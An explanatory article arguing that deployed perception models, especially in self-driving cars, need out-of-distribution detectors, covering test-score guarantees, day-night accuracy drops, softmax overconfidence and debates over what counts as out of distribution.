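# Why deployed machine learning models need out-of-distribution detection, even with very large training sets

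## The assumption that new inputs resemble the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine learning model differs from the data the model was trained on. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model on examples instead of writing rules. This works well for inputs that resemble the examples. For other inputs, the model still returns an output in the usual format, often with a high confidence score, so a wrong output may look no different from a correct one. Engineers can therefore add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if its score passes a threshold.

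The problem matters most where a wrong output leads straight to a physical action, and self-driving cars are the usual example.

### What a driving perception system does

A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Waymo's driverless taxis use lidar (laser ranging) to measure the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras to pick up street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar, which works through heavy rain and fog, to track speed (Waymo, 2026). From these readings the software typically produces a list of nearby objects, each with a class such as "car" or "person", a box marking its position, and a confidence score. Other outputs describe lanes and traffic signals.

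The rest of the driving software uses that list to predict where each object will go and then to choose a path and a speed. Waymo (2021) wrote that without good sensor data, a system will not always classify objects correctly, predict their behaviour or make good driving decisions. If the list has no entry for a pedestrian, a planner that relies on it treats the space the pedestrian occupies as empty.

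Some newer designs merge these stages. EMMA, a Waymo research model, maps camera data directly to a planned trajectory, along with objects and road elements, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Merging the stages changes where errors show up, but the model still depends on training examples, so unfamiliar inputs may still cause errors.

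### Training as the minimisation of average error

To train an object-detection model, a developer starts with images that people have labelled. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on 12,424 daytime images taken in clear weather, from a public collection of driving footage called BDD100K. The labels mark 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses.

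For each image the model produces its boxes and classes, and a loss function compares them with the labels. The loss is a single number that grows as the output moves away from the label. The training program works out the average loss over a small batch of images, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times (100 times, in this experiment). For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a model $f$ and a loss $L$, the quantity that training pushes down is

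$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Statisticians call this the empirical risk. What the developer really wants to lower is the true risk, the expected loss over every input the model could receive:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

Here $P$ is the probability distribution that generates images and labels. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody has access to all of $P$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes minimising empirical risk as a practical strategy that developers use in the hope of approximately minimising the true risk.

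An average weights each kind of input by how often it appears. The daytime images above contain about 51 cars for every bus, so mistakes on buses affect the average far less than mistakes on cars. A situation missing from the images doesn't affect the average at all.

Using the training average, or empirical risk, to estimate the true risk requires assuming that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and later in use, comes from the same distribution $P$, with the same mix of roads, weather, times of day and cameras. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the training set grows.

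Driving data can violate the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed in both respects. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so ten thousand frames from one afternoon's drive contain much less information than ten thousand frames from separate drives. The distribution can also change after training, since a car whose training data was collected during the day may be driven at night.

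### What a test score guarantees

A model could reach a low error on the training images by memorising every label, so developers hold back some labelled images from training and measure the error on those. A short mathematical argument shows how reliable this measurement is.

Take a classifier, a model that assigns one class to each image, and fix it. For each held-out image, write 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the images are i.i.d. draws from $P$, then these ones and zeros are i.i.d. as well, and their expected value is the classifier's true error rate $e$ under $P$. The test error $\hat{e}$ is simply their average. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

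$$\Pr(|\hat{e} - e| \geq t) \leq 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin of error:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The derivation, given in this form in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), requires the classifier to be fixed before the test images influence it. The simple margin no longer applies when developers score a model on the same images they fitted it to, and Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, adds a further penalty for that case. Repeated use of one test set causes a similar problem. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives the example of 20 classifiers compared on the same images, where a 95% guarantee for each does not rule out a misleading score for at least one.

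Suppose a classifier correctly labels 9,900 of 10,000 held-out daytime images, a test accuracy of 99%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{3.689/20{,}000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true accuracy on daytime images is at least 97.6%. This figure is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.2 points.

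The test gives no information about accuracy on night images. The $e$ in the formula is the error rate under the daytime distribution, because all 10,000 images came from it, and the formula has no term for the error rate at night. Suppose that 30% of the images in actual use are night images, and that accuracy on them is an unknown $a$. Overall accuracy is then $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3a$. Since $a$ could be anything from 0 to 1, overall accuracy could be anything from 69.3% to 99.3%. An engineer may have good reasons to expect a value near the top of that range, but the test doesn't provide them.

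Collecting more daytime images barely changes the range from 69.3% to 99.3%. The margin on the daytime figure shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so enlarging the test set a hundredfold, to one million images, cuts that margin from 1.4 points to 0.14.

Dive into Deep Learning describes the same problem at an unnamed company that was training a model to recognise the roadside and added images from a game engine to its training data. The model did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture and the model had learned to recognise that texture.

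### How much darkness costs

Mahin and colleagues measured the day-to-night gap on real images, scoring their daytime-trained models with mAP50, a standard object-detection measure that runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of the model's boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects the model finds), averaged over the classes. A box counts as right if its class is correct and its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

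The best of the five models scored 0.68 on clear daytime test images and 0.32 on night images. All five lost between 50% and 63% of their daytime score at night and between 16% and 35% in rain and snow, but at most 3% in fog. So a scene can look very different from the training images to a person and still give the model little difficulty.

The night, rain, snow and fog images all came from a separate dataset, ACDC, so the loss at night reflects both darkness and any other differences between the two datasets. The near-zero loss in fog suggests that the change of dataset did little harm by itself, though the fog scenes may also have been easier. The night set is also small, with 487 images and only 22 trucks.

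Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, avoided most of this difficulty by using only images from BDD100K. Xu built five training sets of 40,000 images each, varied only the proportion of day and night images, and tested the resulting models only on night images.

| Day images in training | Night images in training | mAP50 at night |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8% |
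| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4% |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5% |

The training set stayed the same size, so size cannot explain the improvement. Xu used a single random seed, which makes the small differences between the lower rows uncertain, but a ten-point gain from the first 5,000 night images is unlikely to be due to chance. Developers can recover most of the loss with a modest amount of the right data, but they first have to know which condition is missing.

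### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Night driving is a covariate shift for a model trained on daytime images. The inputs look different, but the correct labels still belong to the known classes, so a pedestrian in the dark should still be labelled "person". The distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Semantic shift introduces a class that the training labels do not include, such as a horse-drawn carriage when the model has learned only "car", "bus", "truck" and "person". The two shifts can occur together, as when the carriage appears at night.

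Covariate shift and inputs from new classes call for different responses. Under covariate shift, one of the model's classes is still correct, and the ideal model chooses it. This ability is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. When an input belongs to none of the model's classes, such as a carriage shown to a model with no carriage class, the best available response is to flag it, which is OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, applies this distinction to a blurry photograph of a dog, which a model should still recognise as a dog. Researchers disagree about whether a covariate-shifted input should count as out of distribution at all.

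Some changes cannot be detected from the inputs alone. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of every "cat" becoming a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so that no method could detect the change from the pictures. The equivalent for a car would be a change in a local traffic rule that leaves the road looking the same.

### Confidence, scores and thresholds

The easiest place to look for a sign of unfamiliarity is the model's own confidence. A classifier with $K$ classes computes one raw number $z_k$ for each class, and a function called softmax converts these into probabilities:

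$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax confidence is the largest of the softmax probabilities. With raw numbers of 4 for "car", 1 for "bus", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "person", the classifier outputs "car" with a confidence of 0.89. The probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so when the image shows a horse-drawn carriage, the classifier still divides all the probability among cars, buses, trucks and people. Networks often give unfamiliar images like this a high confidence, although the confidence could in principle fall to 0.25 if the probability were spread evenly over the four classes.

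An out-of-distribution detector computes a score $S(x)$ for how unfamiliar an input $x$ is and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. One of the simplest scores is one minus the softmax confidence. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compares this kind of score with several more elaborate ones.

One of the two figures researchers usually report for a detector is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs of one OOD and one familiar image, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect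 one gets 1.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a car's detector has to use one. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. Some benchmarks swap the roles. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of familiar images that a detector flags by mistake when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. Under the usual definition, the detector still rejects 5% of familiar inputs. With a camera that takes ten familiar frames a second, that means a false alarm every two seconds on average.

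In object detection, confidence scores also don't cover objects that the model misses. In their night experiment, Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For their three YOLO models (a widely used family of fast detectors), the average mismatch at night was only about 0.014, slightly smaller than in clear weather, so by this measure their confidence was trustworthy in the dark. But the calculation includes only the boxes that a model produces, and each YOLO model found just 5 of the 22 trucks in the night images. The other 17 had no correct box, and so no confidence score that could have been low. For DETR, which has a different architecture, the mismatch was already 0.44 by day and rose to 0.58 at night, so even the boxes it did produce had misleading scores.

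### The argument for a detector

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, hold that anyone who wants to demonstrate the safety of an autonomous system needs methods that can handle novel situations throughout its life, including the detection of OOD data. The reasoning behind that position has five premises:

1. A model's measured accuracy is guaranteed only for inputs from the distribution that supplied the test images.
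2. On other inputs the model can make errors that its output does not reveal.
3. Even a very large and diverse training set leaves some inputs unfamiliar, and a deployed model will receive some of them.
4. A detector can catch enough of these inputs, with few enough false alarms, to be useful.
5. When the detector raises a flag, the system has a safer action available than relying on the model's output, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a person.

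If all five premises hold, a deployed model whose errors are costly should have a detector. Premise 1 follows from the mathematics of the test score. The others are claims about the world, and each could fail in a particular application. Very large datasets cast the most doubt on premise 3. The fog results show that unfamiliar inputs are not always harmful, so this premise matters only if the model gets some of the inputs that remain unfamiliar wrong.

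Xu disputes the last step of the argument. He considers a detector that acts as a "circuit breaker" after the model has run logically flawed, because a reactive device cannot guarantee safety in advance, and he prefers to improve the training data. He is right that a flag cannot guarantee safety, and it may come when the car is already too close to stop. But premise 5 requires only an action that is safer than carrying on, and a detector can flag a single frame before the car acts on it. Better training data helps with conditions that developers have thought of, and in Xu's experiment he knew beforehand that the missing condition was night.

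Redundant sensors are a more serious alternative to out-of-distribution detection. In fog, for example, radar can pick up an obstacle that the camera model has missed, even if nothing has flagged the camera image as unfamiliar. The more errors the other sensors catch, the less an out-of-distribution detector adds.

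## What counts as out of distribution

An input is out of distribution if it comes from a probability distribution other than the training distribution. The definition doesn't depend on how strange the input looks, how dangerous it is, or whether the model handles it correctly. People also use the term for inputs that are merely rare, that fall outside a car's intended operating conditions, that an attacker has altered, or that the model gets wrong. These groups overlap with out-of-distribution inputs, but they call for different responses.

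### Testing where an input came from

*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treats OOD detection as a statistical test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and flagging the input means rejecting that hypothesis.

A single image could usually have come from more than one source, so the best possible answer is a probability. Writing ID for "in distribution", Bayes' rule gives the odds:

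$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}.$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Training inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The OOD density divided by the training density is $e^{2x-2}$. Although 3 and −3 are equally rare among training inputs, the OOD density is about 55 times the training density at $x = 3$, while the training density is about 3,000 times the OOD density at $x = -3$. If the OOD curve were centred on −2 instead, these two ratios would swap.

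The training data alone is not enough to determine whether an input is out of distribution. A detector's designer also has to assume something, at least implicitly, about what other inputs the model might receive.

Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Lu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes the task as finding inputs outside the categories in the training data, which would exclude a pedestrian at night. The broader definition suits driving better because darkness can halve a model's score without introducing a new category.

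### Rare inputs

Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows a fire engine, and fire engines appear about as often in images from cars in use. A fire engine is then rare but in distribution. Li and colleagues likewise note that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution. If a car moves to a route past a fire station, and one image in ten now shows a fire engine, the distribution has changed, although no single image shows anything new to the model. Only a comparison over many images could reveal that change.

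Under the strict definition, an input can be in distribution even if the model was trained on nothing like it. A training set is a finite sample, so a type of vehicle can belong to the training distribution and still be missing from the images by chance. A detector uses only the images, so it cannot distinguish this case from a true change of distribution. The word "unfamiliar" is useful because it covers any input that does not resemble the training examples, whatever the reason.

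### Inputs outside the design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. Hodge and colleagues show how it differs from the training data with the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market:

- A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. Nobody intended the system to read it.
- A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but it appears in so few training images that the model may not learn it.
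- Another European sign is inside the ODD too, but the model has failed to learn it because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score.

Hodge and colleagues call both European signs out of distribution with respect to the model. Under the stricter definition, a rare sign that appears in the training images is in distribution but poorly learned. More images should help with the rare sign, and different training settings should help with the other European one. The Chinese sign matters only if the car is driven in China.

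Engineers write the ODD down, whereas the training distribution depends on the data they actually collected, and the two can disagree in both directions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD included limits on the aircraft's position and angle, and only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the public training set fell within those limits. A model trained on the whole set would have found the other 4,344 kinds of view familiar, even though they lay outside its ODD. (Dario and colleagues removed them.)

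A system can often check whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD) without analysing the camera image. For example, satellite positioning can show that a car designed for Europe has left it, but not that the sign ahead is missing from the training set. If a car is designed to drive anywhere, its ODD is the whole world, so no input is outside it and the system has to handle every unfamiliar input.

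### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail, usually with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about whether these inputs count as OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists them as one of three kinds of OOD data in the literature, alongside new classes and covariate shift. Dario and colleagues count them as errors on in-distribution inputs, because the altered image looks so much like a normal one.

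An adversarial image of a stop sign is OOD under the definition by source, because an attacker's choices are not part of the process that produced the training images. But a detector that looks for unfamiliar content may miss it, because the image still shows an ordinary stop sign. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of OOD data and adversarial examples, distinguishes attacks on the classifier from attacks meant to get past the OOD detector itself. Since attackers can adapt to the detector and fog cannot, good results in fog are not evidence of protection against an attacker.

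### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the model gets it wrong are separate questions. Take a model trained only on clear daytime images, with a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs attached:

| Input | Model's output | Example | Effect of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Correct | It labels the car ahead "car" on a clear afternoon | Accepts a good output |
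| Familiar | Incorrect | It misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van on the same afternoon | Lets the error through |
| Unfamiliar | Correct | It finds the car ahead in light fog | Raises a needless alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Incorrect | It labels a horse-drawn carriage "truck" | Catches the error |

A model can make errors on familiar inputs, even those it was trained on. One network that Guérin and colleagues examined misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A classifier can't correctly label an input from a new class, because the right answer isn't among its options. Under covariate shift, some of its outputs are correct and others are not.

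### Whether monitors should look for errors instead

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor, a component that accepts or rejects each of the model's outputs during use, should aim at the model's errors and that OOD detection is a poor substitute. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. The ideal monitor accepts every input in $D_f$ and rejects all others, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. The set $D_f$ belongs to one particular model, so two models trained on the same images will usually have different scopes.

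To compare the two aims, Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They took networks trained on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. Using two network architectures for each pairing gave 54 tests. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect detector by flagging exactly those.

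In at least half of the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed an even larger share with altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many images that the model had classified correctly. Six real monitors ranked differently at catching OOD images than at catching errors.

The 7% figure probably understates the problem, because these tests contain far more OOD images than a car would normally encounter. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every OOD image wrong. A perfect OOD detector would catch 95% of the errors if half the images were OOD, but only 17% if one in a hundred were, because most errors would then occur on familiar images.

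The test score already measures a model's errors on familiar images. An engineer who knows about a 5% error rate can plan for it, for instance by combining several frames or adding a radar. The test score does not provide an error rate for unfamiliar images, so a detector that flags them is useful even if it does not fix any of the errors on familiar images.

A monitor also can't observe errors directly, because nobody supplies the correct answer while the car is driving, so it has to rely on signs of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features a prediction normally depends on are missing from the model's internal representation. Unfamiliarity is another sign. Guérin and colleagues accept that the same monitors can serve both aims, and their proposal is mainly about how to score those monitors.

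The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, contains evidence for each side. Their OOD detector measured four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flagged images with extreme values. On ordinary test images, it flagged 19% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, about the same as flagging at random. A monitor that examined the model's internal activity caught the same share of errors while flagging only 11% of the images. But the experiment also showed that a monitor designed to catch errors can fail on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers added heavy noise, the model made errors on 82% of the images, and the internal monitor caught just 6% of those errors, while the OOD detector flagged every image.

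In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently reached a position similar to that of Guérin and colleagues. They compared methods from several research fields on six image datasets and scored them on how well they detected the classifier's failures. No method beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts. Methods from OOD research did best mainly when the new images had nothing to do with the task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. They still treated new classes as a separate question, leaving errors on familiar images out of those tests because counting them would have diluted the result.

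The definition of "out of distribution" (OOD) should not depend on whether the model makes an error. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) instead proposes that "in-distribution" should refer to the images on which the model's prediction matches human expectations. The claim that models make more errors on OOD inputs would then be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Guérin and colleagues are right that a safety monitor should ultimately be scored on the errors it stops and the correct outputs it rejects. If the two concepts are kept separate, experiments can measure whether detecting unfamiliar inputs improves that score.

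### Three hard cases

A scene can be out of distribution even when every object in it is familiar, because the training distribution covers whole scenes. For example, a training set may contain many trucks and tow hitches but no truck being towed at an odd angle. Dario and colleagues count such atypical interactions between objects as a semantic shift, even though no object belongs to a new class. A model may have no difficulty labeling the towed truck but fail badly at predicting where it will go next, because trucks normally move in the direction they face.

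If no training image shows a bus with a pedestrian pictured on its side, an image of one is out of distribution, even though the pictured pedestrian looks like thousands of real ones. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors can struggle to separate inputs that differ greatly in meaning but share textures and shapes. If the training set does include buses with printed people, and the labels correctly mark only the bus, the same image is in distribution and a false "person" detection is an ordinary error.

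**Light fog becoming dense.** There is no natural point at which fog stops belonging to a clear-weather distribution. Dario and colleagues added three levels of artificial fog to their runway images and recorded how often the model made an error and how often the OOD detector raised a flag:

| Fog | Images with a model error | Images flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Light | 24% | 40% |
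| Medium | 26% | 79% |
| Heavy | 29% | 95% |

The number of flags rose much faster than the number of errors. In heavy fog, the detector correctly flagged images as unusual, but the model had handled about 70% of the flagged images correctly. A higher threshold would reduce the number of flags on images the model handles correctly, but somebody has to choose that threshold, and the definition of OOD doesn't provide a value.

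Guérin and colleagues suggest a less vague definition: a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This would work for deciding whether to keep driving in today's weather, but it cannot classify a single frame, and the answer depends on the model. In extreme cases, such as fog so thick that no person could find the pedestrian in the image, it is unclear what the model should output. The usual description of covariate shift, in which the correct labels stay fixed, then no longer fits.

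### The convex-hull objection

A more radical objection is that nearly every new input is out of distribution, in which case the term would distinguish nothing. It draws on Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. An image with $d$ pixel values is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points:

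$$\text{Hull}(X) = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \geq 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a training set is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

In high dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training set. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in even one direction, and a space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point is almost certain to fall outside the hull unless the training set has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points. For $d = 100$ that is about 11 trillion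 points, and even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value.

Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so the researchers also measured real datasets. The problem remained even when a trained network first turned each image into a shorter list of meaningful features. The researchers extracted 512 features from each of a million ImageNet training images and 100,000 test images, then kept a random selection of the features. With 10 features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

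Guérin and colleagues cite this work to argue that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in distribution. That follows if "in distribution" means "inside the hull", but not under the probabilistic definition, because test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images also fall outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation beyond the hull even when all examples are independent and identically distributed.

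The two definitions can classify the same point differently. Suppose every training point and every new point is a random position on the circumference of a circle. However many training points there are, a new point almost always lies outside their hull, because it would have to coincide with one of them to be inside. Yet it comes from the same distribution. The centre of the circle is soon inside the hull as training points are added, but the distribution never produces it. Similarly, averaging a daytime street image and a night one pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that is inside the hull but unlike anything in the training set.

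The guarantee behind a test score also doesn't depend on the hull. Hoeffding's inequality requires the test images and the later inputs to come from the same distribution, and it holds in any number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that the hull is a bad guide to performance because models do well on points outside it, and that researchers need better geometric definitions.

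In practice, a detector has to estimate from a finite set of images whether a new one belongs to the training distribution, often by measuring some kind of distance. Distance can be informative even when membership in the convex hull of the training images is not. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that CIFAR-10 test images lie outside this hull, but not very far outside. A detector has to judge how far an image can lie from the training data, and in which directions, before it counts as out of distribution.

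### Relative to a training set and a task

An input is OOD only with respect to a particular training set. When Xu replaced 5,000 of 40,000 daytime driving images with night images, night scenes became part of the training distribution. Similarly, blur and noise that are OOD for a small model may be in distribution for one trained on images from across the web.

The task also matters, because it determines which labels are correct and which differences between inputs are important. A model that sorts photographs can correctly label a picture of a person on the side of a bus "person", but that label would be wrong for a model that decides when to brake. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot and a medical supply robot in the same hospital, which receive different distributions of inputs because their jobs differ.

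A detector's test score means little unless the developer states what the model was for, which data it learned from and which unfamiliar inputs the test included. Retraining the model on new data changes what counts as unfamiliar, so the engineer also needs to refit and retest the detector.

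## Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar input

A network's confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, but not always, so engineers cannot rely on a confidence threshold alone to detect them. The softmax function has no output for "none of these", training constrains the network only where there are examples, and the network may depend on a feature that stops being informative outside the training data. Any of these can keep the confidence high when the answer is wrong.

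### Forced choice among known classes

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier for pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists that receives an image of a deer. None of the four classes is correct, but the classifier may still label the deer "car" with high confidence.

The rule that the probabilities sum to one would also allow an even split among the four classes. The rest of the explanation lies in how softmax treats the raw numbers $z_k$. Dividing one class probability by another gives

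$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{z_j - z_k},$$

so only the differences between raw numbers matter. Subtract 10 from each of the raw numbers in the earlier example, and −6, −9, −9 and −10 still give a confidence of 0.89. If low raw numbers mean that an image has little in common with a class, an image with these negative numbers resembles none of the four classes, but its softmax confidence is no lower. (The training loss ignores the overall level too, so nothing guarantees that the level is informative.)

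The exponential also turns small differences in score into large ratios of probability. A lead of 1 over another class gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, a lead of 3 gives 20 to 1, and a lead of 5 gives 148 to 1. The network can therefore assign most of the probability to "car" when a deer looks only somewhat more like a car than like a truck or a person. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to this fast growth.

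Adding a class called "other" may not solve the problem, because the developer has to supply examples of it, and training on litter bins and traffic cones does not determine how the network will classify a deer. Some object detectors, including many YOLO models, replace softmax with a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class, so all the scores can be low at once. But the software usually discards boxes with low scores, so the deer would be missing from the list of detected objects.

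### Extrapolation beyond the training data

Suppose a classifier separates trucks from cars by length alone. Let $x$ be the vehicle's length in metres minus 5. The training set contains only vehicles that are 4 or 6 metres long, so $x$ is −1 or 1, and trucks make up 31% of the shorter vehicles and 69% of the longer ones. Logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax, fits these data with

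$$p(\text{truck}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8x}}.$$

At $x = 1$ the probability is 0.69, which matches the data. For a coach 15 metres long, $x = 10$, and the classifier outputs "truck" with a probability of 0.9997. The coach is neither a truck nor a car, and no training vehicle was longer than 6 metres.

The high confidence comes from the formula, which multiplies the odds of "truck" by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, for each extra metre. The training data support that factor only between 4 and 6 metres, but the formula applies it to all longer vehicles too. Many other curves pass through the same two points, including some that return to 0.5 for very long vehicles, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

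*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks can be highly confident about inputs unlike those they were trained on. Many networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(0, t)$, between layers. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. In any region of the input space where the same units output zero, the network is linear, and its raw score for class $k$ is $z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed.

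Take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The image moves along a straight line away from the origin. The network has finitely many linear regions and each is convex, so the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the raw number for class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its softmax probability is

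$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \exp\big(-\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_k)\cdot x + a_k - a_{k^*}\big)}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero, and the confidence approaches 1. The theorem has four conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear. This covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and the usual kinds of pooling.
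- No two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever break it.
- The starting image is not one of the rare ones for which two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$.
- Pixel values can grow without limit.

The theorem does not cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. For networks that it does cover, dividing all the raw numbers by a constant, a common way to soften confidence, only makes confidence rise more slowly. However, Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose raw numbers depend on the distance to the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

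Hein and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the last condition. A camera has a maximum brightness, so pixel values are bounded and real images cannot move away from the origin forever. To test what happens within those bounds, the researchers scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence on each one reached 99.9%. For networks trained on four collections of small images, the median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

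So a network can be extremely confident even when pixel values are bounded. But these images look very different from anything on a road. At the median factor of 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, clipping the image to the valid range sets about 88% of its values to maximum brightness, and a working camera seldom produces such an image. Ordinary images of things the network was not trained to recognize provide more useful evidence.

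### How far confidence falls in practice

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on several kinds of unfamiliar image. The table shows the results for a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes of animals and vehicles, with an error rate of about 9% on familiar images. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 0.1. The last column is for a second network, which was also trained to assign equal probability to every class on noise images.

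| Images shown to the network | Average confidence, normal training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Other kinds of animal and object (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
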